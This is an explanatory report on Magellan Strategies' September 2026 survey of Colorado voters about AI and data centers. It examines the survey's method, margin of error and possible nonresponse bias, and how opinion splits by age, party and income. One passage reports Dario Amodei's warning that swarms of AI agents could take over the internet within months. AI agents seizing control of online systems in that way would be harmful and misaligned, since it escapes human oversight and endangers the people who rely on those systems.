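# The September 2026 Colorado survey on AI and data centers

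## What is the Colorado survey, and what did it find?

The Colorado 2026 AI & Data Center Opinion Survey is a poll of 1,389 registered voters in Colorado, meaning people on the state's voter roll, whether or not they vote in a given election. Magellan Strategies, a polling firm in Broomfield, between Denver and Boulder, conducted the interviews from August 26 to September 2, 2026 and published the results on September 13. The subjects are artificial intelligence (AI) and the data centers that companies are building to run it. The firm's founder, Flaherty (2026), in *Colorado 2026 AI & Data Center Opinion Survey*, gives three headline results:

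- 66% of the voters view AI unfavorably.
- 77% expect AI to eliminate jobs.
- 82% oppose a data center in their city or town.

Magellan texted voters a link to an online questionnaire, a method called text-to-web. It then weighted the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matched the state's registered voters on gender, age, party affiliation and congressional district. Flaherty puts the margin of error at 2.63 percentage points. About 95 times in 100, chance in drawing the sample would shift a result by no more than that.

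### Who ran the survey

Most of Magellan's work is much less newsworthy than this survey. Magellan Strategies' home page, *Public Opinion Polling & Survey Research*, lists four groups of customers: local governments, school districts, special districts and public policy organizations. (A special district is a local body that provides one kind of service, such as fire protection, libraries or water.) Colorado's constitution generally requires governments to ask voters before raising taxes, so a town that wants money for a fire station has good reason to find out beforehand how the vote would go.

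Most of the projects Magellan Strategies advertises to governments are of this kind. In June 2025 the firm interviewed 1,506 registered voters in the city of Westminster about a measure to fund fire services and roads. A year earlier it had asked 1,522 voters in Adams County about a detention center. In Winter Park, a ski town with about 900 adults, it surveyed 255 full-time and part-time residents. Magellan Strategies' *Montezuma County Voter Opinion Survey Topline Results* (2026) reports interviews with 588 voters about a sales tax measure, conducted over three days in May.

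Magellan Strategies' *Healthier Colorado Summer 2025 Voter Opinion Survey* (2025), a statewide poll conducted for a health advocacy organization, had 675 respondents, about half as many as the AI survey. The policy subjects that Magellan Strategies lists for its work since 2007 include healthcare, housing, transit, homelessness and social media regulation, but not AI.

Flaherty writes that Magellan designed and paid for the AI survey, and that no outside person or organization sponsored the questions, helped develop them or saw them before the interviews began. This matters because a sponsor with a stake in the results, such as a data center developer or an environmental group, could influence the wording or withhold unwelcome findings. The assurance comes from the firm itself, but it is consistent with the firm's earlier practice. Magellan also paid for the poll in its *Colorado 2025 Public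 Education Survey Overview* (2025), which surveyed 1,078 registered voters the previous October, and gave much the same assurance about the questions.

Magellan has a commercial interest in being noticed. Flaherty says the firm published the results to give local governments, school districts and policy organizations clear data on two issues they have to decide. Those groups are the firm's customers, and a free survey on a hot subject is good advertising to them. That gives Magellan a motive to pick a timely topic and perhaps to favor striking numbers. It has a less obvious reason to want results against AI rather than for it, since it sells to towns that welcome data centers as well as to towns that don't.

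Both of the firm's founders have worked for Republican or conservative groups. According to Magellan Strategies' *Our Team*, David Flaherty worked in Washington from 1992 to 2006, including at the Republican National Committee and at Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. His co-founder and wife, Jennifer Flaherty, has drawn up district maps and voter databases for Republican legislators and state parties. The firm used to work for Republican candidates but now calls itself nonpartisan, and its recent work gives some support to that. Axios' *Trump policies deeply unpopular in Colorado poll* (2025) described a Magellan survey from September 2025 as independent. In that survey, 59% of voters disapproved of President Trump's performance and 41% approved, a result that a Republican pollster would be unlikely to publicize. Republicans were also the party friendliest to AI, so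 any remaining Republican lean would more likely have made the AI results too favorable to AI than too negative.

Magellan's write-up of the survey also includes the firm's own commentary. It argued that a new data center would be harder for AI companies to defend in Colorado than a fracking well 100 feet from a school would be for oil and gas companies. KOA's *Ryan Winger Data Analysis at Magellan Strategies on Coloradans' Views of AI* (2026), the Denver radio station's page for a September 17 appearance by Magellan's director of data analysis, highlighted that line. Fracking, the practice of forcing fluid into rock to release oil and gas, has been a bitter subject in Colorado for years. But the survey's list of topics doesn't include oil and gas, so the comparison is a pollster's judgment after 20 years of asking Coloradans about other things, not a finding from the 1,389 voters surveyed.

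### What Magellan asked

The questionnaire had an AI part and a data center part. Flaherty sets out the AI topics in this order:

1. Personal and workplace use of AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.
2. Overall opinion of AI, favorable or unfavorable. The 66% comes from here.
3. The effect voters expect AI to have on twelve areas of life, among them medicine, social media and elections.
4. The effect of AI on jobs, the source of the 77%.
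5. Comfort with local governments and school districts adopting AI.
6. Opinions of the companies building AI and of the people who run them. Voters rated Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example.
7. Trust in AI companies, on eleven separate measures.
8. The importance of staying ahead of Chinese AI companies.

The data center part was shorter:

1. Familiarity with data centers, and what information about them voters had seen.
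2. Support for or opposition to construction at four distances from the voter's home. The 82% belongs to one of the four, the voter's own city or town.
3. The best path for a local government that is weighing a project. A ban on construction was one possible answer and new zoning rules were another.
4. Agreement or disagreement with eight statements about data centers.

In *Majority of Coloradans Dislike AI, New Survey Finds*, a report for the nonprofit news site Colorado Newsline, Wilson (2026) notes that 60% of respondents had used AI tools in the previous year. Voters' expectations of AI varied across the twelve areas of life. Medicine was the most favorably rated, with 40% expecting AI to do good there, while 74% expected a negative effect on social media.

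Some of the eight statements about data centers concerned heavy use of power and water, but voters could also agree that the benefits to the local economy outweigh the potential impact. Including a favorable statement is somewhat reassuring, because a list of only criticisms can push people toward agreeing with all of them.

The order of the questions may also have affected the results. If the questions followed the order of Flaherty's list, voters were asked about data centers after a long series of questions about job losses, unpopular executives and whether they trust AI companies. Pollsters have known for decades that earlier questions can influence later answers. Someone who has just rated Mark Zuckerberg, for example, may be a little less favorable toward a data center that his company could use. The AI favorability question came early, so this would have affected it much less.

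Five of the questions were open-ended, so voters typed explanations in their own words. One woman in Adams County called AI "a massive, terrifying economic ticking time bomb". A man in Pueblo thought it had great potential to advance society "if used correctly". Comments like these help show what people have in mind when they tick "unfavorable", but a handful of quotations cannot show how common a view is. Magellan published the comments in full, along with the overall results and the crosstabs, which break the answers down by group.

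### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software. The computers sit in rows of racks, and the building also holds cooling equipment and usually backup generators for when the grid fails. Email, bank records and streamed films have depended on data centers for many years, mostly unnoticed by people outside the industry.

By 2026, many Americans had at least a rough idea of what a data center is. In a national poll of 1,000 registered voters in early May, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 72% said they knew what one is, 15% said they did not and 13% were unsure. The pollsters asked those who said they knew for a short description, and most described what a data center does or what people use it for. Only about 1% of all the voters polled described it by the resources it consumes, even though much of the public argument is about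 that consumption.

AI has increased the demand for these buildings. A developer first has to train an AI model, which means running huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, until its output improves. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to put many of them close together.

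Using the finished model also takes computing. To serve an ordinary web page, a computer often does little more than find a stored file and send it. A chatbot has to compose each reply from scratch, a fragment of a word at a time, and it repeats the model's calculations for nearly every fragment. Demand for chips therefore grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which operators have to remove, and some cooling systems use a lot of water.

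A data center's size is usually measured in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts, enough to run about a thousand microwave ovens at once. The figure describes how much electricity the site can draw at any one moment, not how much it uses over a month or a year. A site that drew one megawatt continuously for a year would use about as much electricity as 800 average American homes.

Very large data centers, which the industry calls hyperscale, usually draw 100 megawatts or more. By the same arithmetic, that is as much power as about 80,000 homes use, though a site seldom runs at full capacity all the time. Smaller data centers may draw only a few megawatts. So the phrase "a data center in your city or town" can mean a building that few neighbors would notice or one that needs its own power plant.

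Scientific American describes an example of the second kind in Southaven, Mississippi, where a power plant feeds a SpaceXAI data center just across the state line in Memphis. By July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary gas turbines at the plant, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. In Colorado, the data center company QTS was expanding its site in Aurora, on Denver's eastern side, in August 2026, the month the interviews began.

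### What was in the news at the time

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Wilson writes that within hours Altman, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had publicly agreed that safety should come before growth. Magellan released its survey the next day, and Wilson's story on September 14 reported it together with the executives' statements. Readers could easily have taken the results for a reaction to that weekend's headlines.

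Amodei's call for a slowdown could not have influenced the survey, because Magellan finished its interviews on September 2, ten days before he spoke. Jacob Coxon's departure, which helped set off the debate, almost certainly came too late as well. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* places the departure only a few days before Amodei's call. The 66% who view AI unfavorably had formed that opinion while the heads of these companies were still, in public, mostly pressing ahead. If anyone puts the same questions to Colorado voters again, the September figures can serve as a baseline from before the industry's leaders asked for a slowdown.

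However, data centers were already a political issue when the voters responded. Three days after the interviews ended, Javaid (2026), in *Voters are fed up with data centers*, reported for NPR that Democrats and Republicans had both spent millions of dollars on campaign ads attacking data centers ahead of the November elections. Protesters had held a nationwide day of action against AI data centers on July 18. In Colorado, local governments had already begun to adopt moratoriums, which are temporary halts on new projects. At least some of this had probably reached the people who opened Magellan's text message, and it is far more relevant to the 82% who oppose a local data center than anything Amodei wrote.

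## How well do 1,389 answers represent Colorado's voters?

The survey is good enough to show that most registered voters in Colorado oppose a data center in their own city or town, and probably that most view AI unfavorably. The exact percentages are less certain. Magellan's margin of error of 2.63 points covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and it is probably too small even for that.

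### From the voter roll to the questionnaire

The voter roll is a strong starting point because it lists everyone whose opinion the survey is about. Magellan Strategies says in *The Ultimate Guide to Ballot Measure Survey Research* that it keeps its own database of registered voters. It prefers to text a random sample of them, as it describes in *Anyone Can Publish a Poll*.

Many online polls instead draw respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. *Texting for Research* (2025), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), summarizes an Australian study that ran eight surveys side by side in 2022. The four that used opt-in panels were generally less accurate than the four that used random samples, one of which recruited people by text. In some cases the difference was slight.

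Magellan invites voters by text, so it has to match cell phone numbers to the names in its sample. Magellan Strategies reports in *The Power, Reach, and Flexibility of MMS Text Survey Data Collection* that its coverage in Colorado averages about 50% and is sometimes higher, so roughly half the state's voters probably had no chance of being invited. This would skew the results only if those voters think differently about AI from the rest. People who have recently moved or changed numbers are presumably harder to match, and they tend to be younger.

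The invitation is an MMS, a text message that can carry a picture. Magellan Strategies includes a logo or other image because it finds that people respond better to something that looks official. In its community surveys, it sends each person several texts. Some may never arrive, because phone companies can block them. According to AAPOR, senders should get a person's consent before texting under the wireless industry's guidelines. A pollster can't do that when the text is the first contact, and phone companies have increasingly enforced the guidelines as strict rules.

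Tapping the link takes a voter to a web questionnaire. Magellan began its May survey in Montezuma County by asking people to confirm that they were registered to vote there. A check like this helps when a voter's phone number now belongs to someone else.

Texting is also cheap. Magellan says a call center charges $40 to $60 per cell phone interview, so 1,389 of them would have cost roughly $56,000 to $83,000, a lot for a firm paying for its own survey. However, some people ignore texts or dislike filling in forms on a phone. Magellan adds telephone interviews to its ballot measure surveys to reach older households, but Flaherty mentions only texts for the AI survey.

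### How weighting works

The people who answer a survey never match the population exactly, so pollsters give some responses more weight than others. Suppose women are 52% of registered voters but 58% of respondents. The pollster would count each woman's response as 52/58, or 0.90, of a response and each man's as 48/42, or 1.14. Wilson reports that 74% of women and 58% of men view AI unfavorably. With those figures, the weighting would lower the overall unfavorable share from 67.3% to 66.3%.

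Age makes a bigger difference. AI is unpopular with 81% of voters aged 18 to 44, but with only 55% of those aged 45 to 64 and 49% of those over 65. Without weighting by age, a sample with too many voters over 65 could have understated AI's unpopularity by several points.

Because of the age gap, the share of people who turn out to vote and view AI unfavorably could also differ from the survey's 66%. Magellan weighted the AI survey to match all registered voters, including those who rarely vote. In Montezuma County, it instead weighted to the expected turnout in a midterm election, when voters are older on average. If each of the three age groups made up a third of the electorate, 62% would view AI unfavorably.

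Weighting can give a group its proper share of the total, but it can't make the people who answered typical of their group. If the only retirees who reply are comfortable with smartphones, counting them more heavily still leaves out the retirees who aren't.

### The margin of error

Magellan's figure comes from a standard formula:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a particular answer. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how much p would typically vary from one random sample to the next. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Since p × (1 − p) is largest when opinion splits evenly, pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin:

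1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,389) = 0.0263, or 2.63 points

This exactly matches the published margin. The same formula gives a slightly smaller margin for lopsided results, about 2.0 points for the 82%. It also gives the 2.91-point margin of Magellan Strategies' *Colorado 2025 Voter Opinion Survey* (2025), which had 1,136 respondents.

However, the formula is correct only for a simple random sample, in which every voter has the same chance of selection and everyone selected answers. Neither is true of a text survey. Weighting adds further uncertainty, because a result depends more on luck when some people's answers count for much more than others'. If weighting raises the variance (the square of the standard error) by half, 1,389 answers give only as much precision as 926 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows to 3.2 points.

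An increase of half in the variance is a reasonable guess. The *Colorado Political Climate Survey* (Sokhey, Glenn and Adler, 2026), a University of Colorado Boulder poll of 800 residents from an opt-in panel, reports a margin of error of 4.23 points. The simple formula would give 3.46, which means the poll's variance is almost exactly 50% higher than that formula assumes. Magellan is not the only pollster to use the simple formula. The Women's Foundation of Colorado's *2026 Poll Toplines* (2026), a survey of 725 women and gender-expansive voters recruited by text, reports the 3.6 points that the formula gives, even though the pollsters interviewed extra Hispanic, Black and Asian American voters and then weighted the results.

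Margins are much wider for parts of the sample. For a group of 300 people, the formula gives 5.7 points, before any allowance for weighting. The margin on the difference between two groups of that size is 8 points, because chance affects both. So if each age group had about 300 respondents, chance could easily explain the 6-point gap between voters aged 45 to 64 and voters over 65, but not the 26-point gap between the youngest group and the middle one.

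The margin of error of 2.63 points covers only sampling error, which comes from interviewing some voters instead of all of them. Marquette Law School (2026) warns of its own polls that this is "only one of many potential sources of error". In experiments with questions about data centers, pollsters have found that wording can move the result by more than 2.63 points. The order of the questions also affects the result, and a larger sample would not have fixed either problem.

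### Who answers a text message?

Magellan Strategies' description of its method doesn't include a response rate, the share of invited people who completed the survey. The company's published list of what a credible pollster should disclose doesn't include it either. Under AAPOR's guide, researchers who survey by text should report one.

The Colorado survey's response rate was probably very low. *Using Texting to Pre-Paid Cells to Reach Underrepresented Populations* (McPhee, Collins and Kline, 2026) describes how the polling firm SSRS texted people on prepaid phones and offered them $10 for a short survey. The response rates in three rounds were 0.36%, 0.42% and 0.70%. About 2.3% of people agreed to take part, and 30% of those finished the questionnaire.

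Registered voters are probably easier to recruit than prepaid phone users, who tend to be younger, poorer and less likely to vote. Even so, at a response rate of 1%, Magellan would have had to text about 139,000 people to get its 1,389 answers.

A survey can be accurate even if only 1% of people respond, as long as AI's critics and supporters are equally likely to answer. In a 2019 study that AAPOR summarizes, Kevin Collins and Nathaniel Lubin compared text polls with New York Times/Siena College polls in 20 congressional districts. The text polls' average error was only 0.3 points higher, and they got better response rates in every comparable demographic group except the oldest.

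That is encouraging, but only partly relevant to Magellan's survey. Collins and Lubin's interviewers asked their questions in the text conversation itself rather than through a link to a website. They were also measuring how people would vote, which party registration helps to predict. A pollster who has too many Democrats can see this in the voter file and correct it, but the file doesn't record opinions of AI.

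### Education and race

Magellan did not weight its results by education or race. In 2016, many state polls did not weight by education either. They interviewed too many college graduates, who leaned toward Hillary Clinton, which is partly why they underestimated Donald Trump.

Texting doesn't remove this problem. AAPOR's guide describes a 2021 Texas test of telephone interviews and recruitment by text, mail and internet panel, in which all four methods overrepresented college graduates and non-Hispanic white adults. But a different list of phone numbers can reverse the pattern. McPhee and colleagues found that 22.7% of the prepaid users who answered SSRS's texts had a college degree, compared with 46.9% of the people SSRS recruited by address. Magellan's list consists of registered voters with a known cell phone number, so it probably resembles the Texas samples more than the prepaid one.

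If the sample did have too many graduates, AI is probably even less popular than the survey suggests. Wilson notes that favorable views of AI rise with income, to nearly an even split among voters who make at least $200,000 a year, and graduates earn more on average. Too many white respondents would push the result the other way. The advocacy group Climate Power (2026) published national polling on AI and data centers that breaks down net ratings, meaning positive answers minus negative ones, by race and education:

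- Black: +13.5
- Hispanic: +9.4
- White with a college degree: +1.6
- White without a degree: −2.2

Neither effect is likely to be large. The error from a missing weight is roughly the group's excess share of the sample multiplied by the difference in opinion between that group and everyone else. Suppose graduates made up 60% of Magellan's respondents but only 45% of registered voters, and were 10 points less likely to view AI unfavorably. The survey would then understate unfavorable views by 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 points. If white voters were overrepresented by 10 points and were 8 points more negative, it would overstate unfavorable views by 0.8 points. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be much more extreme to put the 66% majority in doubt.

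Still, Magellan could have included both weights. The Women's Foundation of Colorado's pollsters used census data and the voter file to weight by race, education and past turnout as well as age, region and party. Magellan's own advice is inconsistent. Its guide to ballot surveys treats questions about education and race as optional, while *Anyone Can Publish a Poll* tells readers to look for the race, education and income of a poll's respondents.

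### What if opponents were keener to answer?

A bigger worry is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from people who don't. For example, two unaffiliated 45-year-old women might live on the same street in Aurora. One is furious about the data center nearby and taps the survey link, while the other has never thought much about data centers and deletes the message. Weighting can't correct for the missing woman because the two are identical on all four characteristics Magellan weights by.

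The survey's length could make this worse, especially as some questions required typing. People with strong feelings are more likely to finish such a survey.

The bias could also run the other way, with too few AI skeptics in the sample. FOX 13 News' *Political text messages* (2026) reports that pollsters have trouble reaching people who fear that texted survey links are AI scams. Those people are unlikely to favor AI, while people who are comfortable answering surveys on their phones may also be more comfortable with chatbots.

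Suppose, for example, that Magellan texted 100,000 voters, of whom 75,000 opposed a local data center and 25,000 did not. If 1.5% of the opponents and 1% of the others answered, there would be 1,125 opponents and 250 others, for a total of 1,375 respondents, close to the actual 1,389. The survey would then overstate opposition by about seven points, at 82% instead of 75%.

The same arithmetic works for any result. Dividing the observed odds (82 to 18, for example) by how many times likelier the first group was to answer the survey gives the adjusted odds, which can then be converted back into a percentage. In the table, "critics" are the people who gave the answer in the headline.

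| Headline result | Observed | True share if critics were 1.5 times as likely to answer | True share if critics were twice as likely | How much likelier critics must be for a true share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose a data center in their city or town | 82% | 75% | 69% | 4.6 times |
| Expect AI to eliminate jobs | 77% | 69% | 63% | 3.3 times |
| View AI unfavorably | 66% | 56% | 49% | 1.9 times |

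It's very hard to explain the majority against local data centers by who chose to answer. Opponents would have to be more than four times as likely to answer as everyone else, even among people of the same age, gender, party and district. The 66% with unfavorable views of AI is less certain. A modest majority would remain if they were 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, but not if they were twice as likely. A factor of two is large for a survey of ordinary voters, but it's hard to rule out without more information from Magellan. If everyone else were instead 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true figures would be 87% against local data centers and 74% with unfavorable views of AI.

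Who answered depends partly on how the invitation was worded. An invitation to a survey on AI and data centers would have attracted more people with strong views on those topics than one that mentioned only "issues facing Colorado."

### Magellan's polling record

The usual way to check a pollster is to compare its last polls before an election with the result. Magellan Strategies no longer publishes polls on candidates, so there is little recent evidence of this kind. Its older record is mixed. Critics singled out its polling in the 2010 race for Colorado governor as too favorable to Tom Tancredo, who lost to John Hickenlooper 51% to 36%. A year later, the firm correctly predicted the winner of a special election for Congress in New York. We can't learn much about a text-to-web survey in 2026 from polls this old.

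Colorado polls can be wrong. In 2022, published polls showed the Republican candidates for senator and governor losing by single digits, but they lost by 14 and 19 points. Fox Sports Radio's *Magellan Strategies' David Flaherty on Pollsters Getting It Wrong* (2022) advertises an interview with Flaherty about those errors but doesn't identify any of the polls as Magellan's.

In the firm's 2025 statewide survey, which Axios reported, 41% of respondents approved of President Trump. That is close to the 43% of the state's vote he won in 2024, so the sample's partisan balance looks plausible. This rough check doesn't show whether people who dislike AI are more likely to answer a survey about it.

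Published pollster ratings are not much help in judging this survey. Morris's *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538* describes a system that graded 540 polling organizations on their accuracy in past elections and their openness about methods. ABC News, which owned the polling site 538, closed it in 2025. Any accuracy grade for Magellan would in any case be based on its candidate polls, which it has stopped publishing.

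Magellan does better on openness. For the AI survey, it published its questions in order, its crosstabs and its open-ended answers, as it says pollsters should in *Anyone Can Publish a Poll*. It wrote that article after a made-up firm called Median Strategies fooled people on social media, and at least one campaign, with invented election polls. However, the introduction to Magellan's Montezuma County results gives 588 respondents and a margin of error of 3.99 points, while the page footers give 707 and 3.62.

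The firm also has a commercial reason to be accurate, since a town that puts a tax on the ballot because of a Magellan poll will soon find out whether the poll was right. Magellan Strategies' *About Us* credits Flaherty with helping hundreds of Colorado governments, school districts and other groups win approval for their measures. But the firm advises clients on campaigns and ballot language too, and that advice may have contributed as much to those wins as the accuracy of its surveys.

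## Who views AI unfavorably, and why?

In Magellan's survey, younger voters, women and non-Republicans were the most likely to view AI unfavorably. Views differed most by age, with 81% of voters aged 18 to 44 viewing AI unfavorably, compared with 55% of those aged 45 to 64 and 49% of those over 65. The gap between women (74%) and men (58%) was half that between the youngest and oldest groups.

Wilson reports that 48% of Republicans view AI favorably, compared with 25% of unaffiliated voters (those registered with no party) and 20% of Democrats. Opinion also becomes less unfavorable as income rises, and is almost evenly split at $200,000 a year.

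Only about one voter in twenty had no opinion of AI. Sixty-six percent view it unfavorably, and the party figures imply that about 29% view it favorably, given that about half of Colorado's registered voters are unaffiliated and roughly a quarter belong to each major party.

Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. The sample probably had about 320 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of at least 5.5 points, so Republicans could lean either way on AI. The 5-point gap between unaffiliated voters and Democrats could also be due to chance.

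### Party, gender and income

The partisan divide is fairly new. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of companies by reputation, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans that the federal government can regulate AI effectively. President Trump, who returned to office during this period, rejects calls for regulation and sees AI as a race with China, so some Democrats may be reacting to him as much as to the technology.

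But party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because unaffiliated Coloradans were nearly as negative as Democrats. Texas has the same party order, with a wider gap between Democrats and independents. In Texas Politics Project's *Texans' opposition to data centers aligns with their ambivalence toward AI*, 61% of Democrats and 47% of independents expected AI to hurt the economy.

The difference between women and men also appears nationally. Four days after Magellan's results came out, Navigator Research, a project led by Democratic pollsters, published a national poll in which 58% of men under 55 viewed AI favorably, compared with 36% of women under 55 (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). Men use AI a little more, but not enough to explain this gap. In Navigator's previous poll, 18% of men used AI tools several times a day, compared with 15% of everyone (Russell,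 Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*).

How often people use AI may explain more of the income pattern. Boudreau found that 67% of Americans making over $100,000 used AI at least once a week, compared with 55% overall. People with well-paid office jobs can often use AI for reports and spreadsheets, while roofers and nursing aides have less use for it. However, people in their twenties earn less than people in their fifties, so some of the apparent effect of income could be an effect of age.

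### Using AI and disliking it

It may seem odd that 60% of the Colorado voters had used AI tools in the previous year when 66% view AI unfavorably. The two groups must overlap:

60% + 66% − 100% = 26%

At least 26% of voters, or 43% of AI users, have used AI and view it unfavorably. This follows because 60% of voters have used AI, but only 34% do not view it unfavorably. Even if all of that 34% had used AI, the other users, who make up 26% of voters, would all view it unfavorably.

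The 26% overlap between AI users and critics is a minimum, and the real figure is probably larger. If opinion had nothing to do with use, the overlap would be 40% of voters (0.60 × 0.66). But Russell and colleagues found that people who use AI often are more favorable, so a figure between 26% and 40% is most likely. The overlap must be larger among voters under 45, since at least 41% of them would be both users and critics even if they used AI no more than other Coloradans.

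Both use and dislike of AI have also grown nationally. In Navigator's December 2025 poll, about half of Americans used AI at least once a week and 15% used it several times a day. By September 2026, those shares were 55% and 19%. (The summary of Boudreau's report says that a majority use AI at least once a day, but the detailed results say once a week.) Over the same nine months, the share who viewed AI favorably fell from 49% to 42%, and the unfavorable share rose from 41% to 51%. Critics also felt more strongly than supporters, with 29% of Americans viewing AI very unfavorably and 13% very favorably.

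People can use something and still wish it were less common without being inconsistent. A commuter who hates what traffic has done to Denver may still drive to work, because leaving the car at home would barely change the traffic. Likewise, a voter who views AI unfavorably may still use ChatGPT, because giving it up wouldn't save anyone's job.

Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults suggests that many people separate their own experience with AI from its effect on society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots. Thirty percent of all adults, or about six in ten users, said chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% of all adults said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. The gap was much smaller for AI's effect on them personally, which 31% expected to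 be negative and 23% expected to be positive.

Some users may also have had little choice about using AI, or little experience with it. About 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work, and some of their employers presumably expect it. About half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey use them less than daily, and a Coloradan who tried one once last winter could have counted as a user in Magellan's survey.

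### Why are younger voters so negative?

National polls give mixed results on whether young people are the most negative about AI, and none has a gap close to Colorado's 32 points. The table adds a second Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) analyzes that survey.

| Survey | Negative answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
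|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (Colorado) | View AI unfavorably | 81% (18 to 44) | 49% (over 65) |
| Boudreau | View AI unfavorably | 46% (under 55) | 56% (55 and over) |
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI | 55% (18 to 29) | 59% (65 and over) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Expect AI to be bad for society | 48% (18 to 29) | 37% (50 and over) |

Older Coloradans seem to view AI much as older Americans do, or slightly less negatively. Younger Colorado voters differ more from their national peers, so the 81% figure for them deserves more caution than the figures for other age groups.

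The form of the question probably explains part of the difference. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Navigator's question was closer to Magellan's, and its respondents under 55 were almost evenly split. Nonresponse bias alone could turn an even split into 81 to 19 only if young critics of AI were about four times as likely as other young voters to answer Magellan's text. That is implausible, though a smaller bias could have added several points to the unfavorable share.

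Party doesn't explain much of the 32-point age gap either. Suppose the share of Republicans were 20 percentage points lower among voters under 45 than among those over 65, and Republicans were 25 points less likely than everyone else to view AI unfavorably. Party would then account for 0.20 × 25, or 5 points, of the gap.

There is better evidence that young people's opinions have changed quickly. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. That share was 39% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among people 65 and over, nearly all of the increase had happened by 2023. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good similarly rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. A good explanation should therefore account for the rise among young adults since 2024 as well as the difference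 between young and old.

Concern that AI will harm thinking and relationships is the explanation that best fits the age gap. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Both figures were about 20 points higher than among people 65 and over.

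Young people have also seen AI enter their classrooms, and many worry about its effect on learning. Gallup polled 1,572 members of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2012), according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). Of the adults, 83% thought AI built to finish tasks faster was likely to make learning harder, as did 74% of those still at school. Early research gives the worry some support. Stewart and Tanner describe a 2025 MIT Media Lab experiment in which people who wrote an essay with a language model had trouble quoting their own work afterwards.

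**Concern about jobs** fits the timing well as an explanation. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026. Over the past year, the share of Generation Z who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31%, while excitement fell from 36% to 22%. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that worse prospects for entry-level workers may explain the anger.

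Worry about jobs doesn't easily explain the age gap in views of AI. In Pew's June survey, people aged 30 to 64 were as likely as the young to expect job losses, yet Coloradans aged 45 to 64 were 26 points less likely than younger voters to view AI unfavorably. Magellan's youngest group runs up to age 44, so it includes nearly all millennials as well as the adults of Generation Z. In the Axios Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm their own job opportunities and wages, compared with 33% of millennials, the lowest share of any generation that The Washington Times (2026) lists. Fear for their careers may well have turned many people in their early twenties against AI, but it's a weaker explanation for the views of 40-year-olds.

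**Distrust of technology companies.** Adults under 45 grew up or started their careers with social media, and many are disappointed with it. Stewart and Tanner cite a 2023 analysis in which the youngest Americans had lost confidence in major technology firms faster than any other age group. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. This fits both the age gap and the timing, but dislike of AI could also cause the distrust, since people who come to dislike AI for other reasons will probably trust the businesses using it less.

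**The environment.** In Generation Z, 49% are very or extremely concerned about the environmental effects of data centers, compared with 37% of all adults. But young people don't lead the opposition to the data centers themselves. Boudreau found that 63% of people aged 55 and over opposed a data center in their community, compared with 58% of all Americans.

More exposure to AI seems unlikely to explain younger voters' views by itself. Three quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 use AI at least once a week, and frequent users tend to like it more, so exposure alone should make younger voters view AI more favorably. But the Walton Family Foundation (2026), which commissioned the Gallup poll of Generation Z, reports that even daily users had become less positive over the previous year.

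Fears about AI's effects on thinking and relationships have the most evidence as a reason for the age gap. There is also good evidence that job fears are a reason for the recent change among people in their twenties. These surveys can't properly separate the explanations, because people who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about the others too.

### Medicine, social media and elections

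Voters were most favorable about AI in medicine, but even there only 40% expected it to do good. Most expected it to have a negative effect on elections (73%) and social media (74%).

Voters' twelve answers reflect more than a general like or dislike of AI. Since 66% view AI unfavorably and 40% expect it to help medicine, at least 6% must do both. And 74% expect AI to harm social media, so at least 8% expect that harm even though they don't view AI unfavorably.

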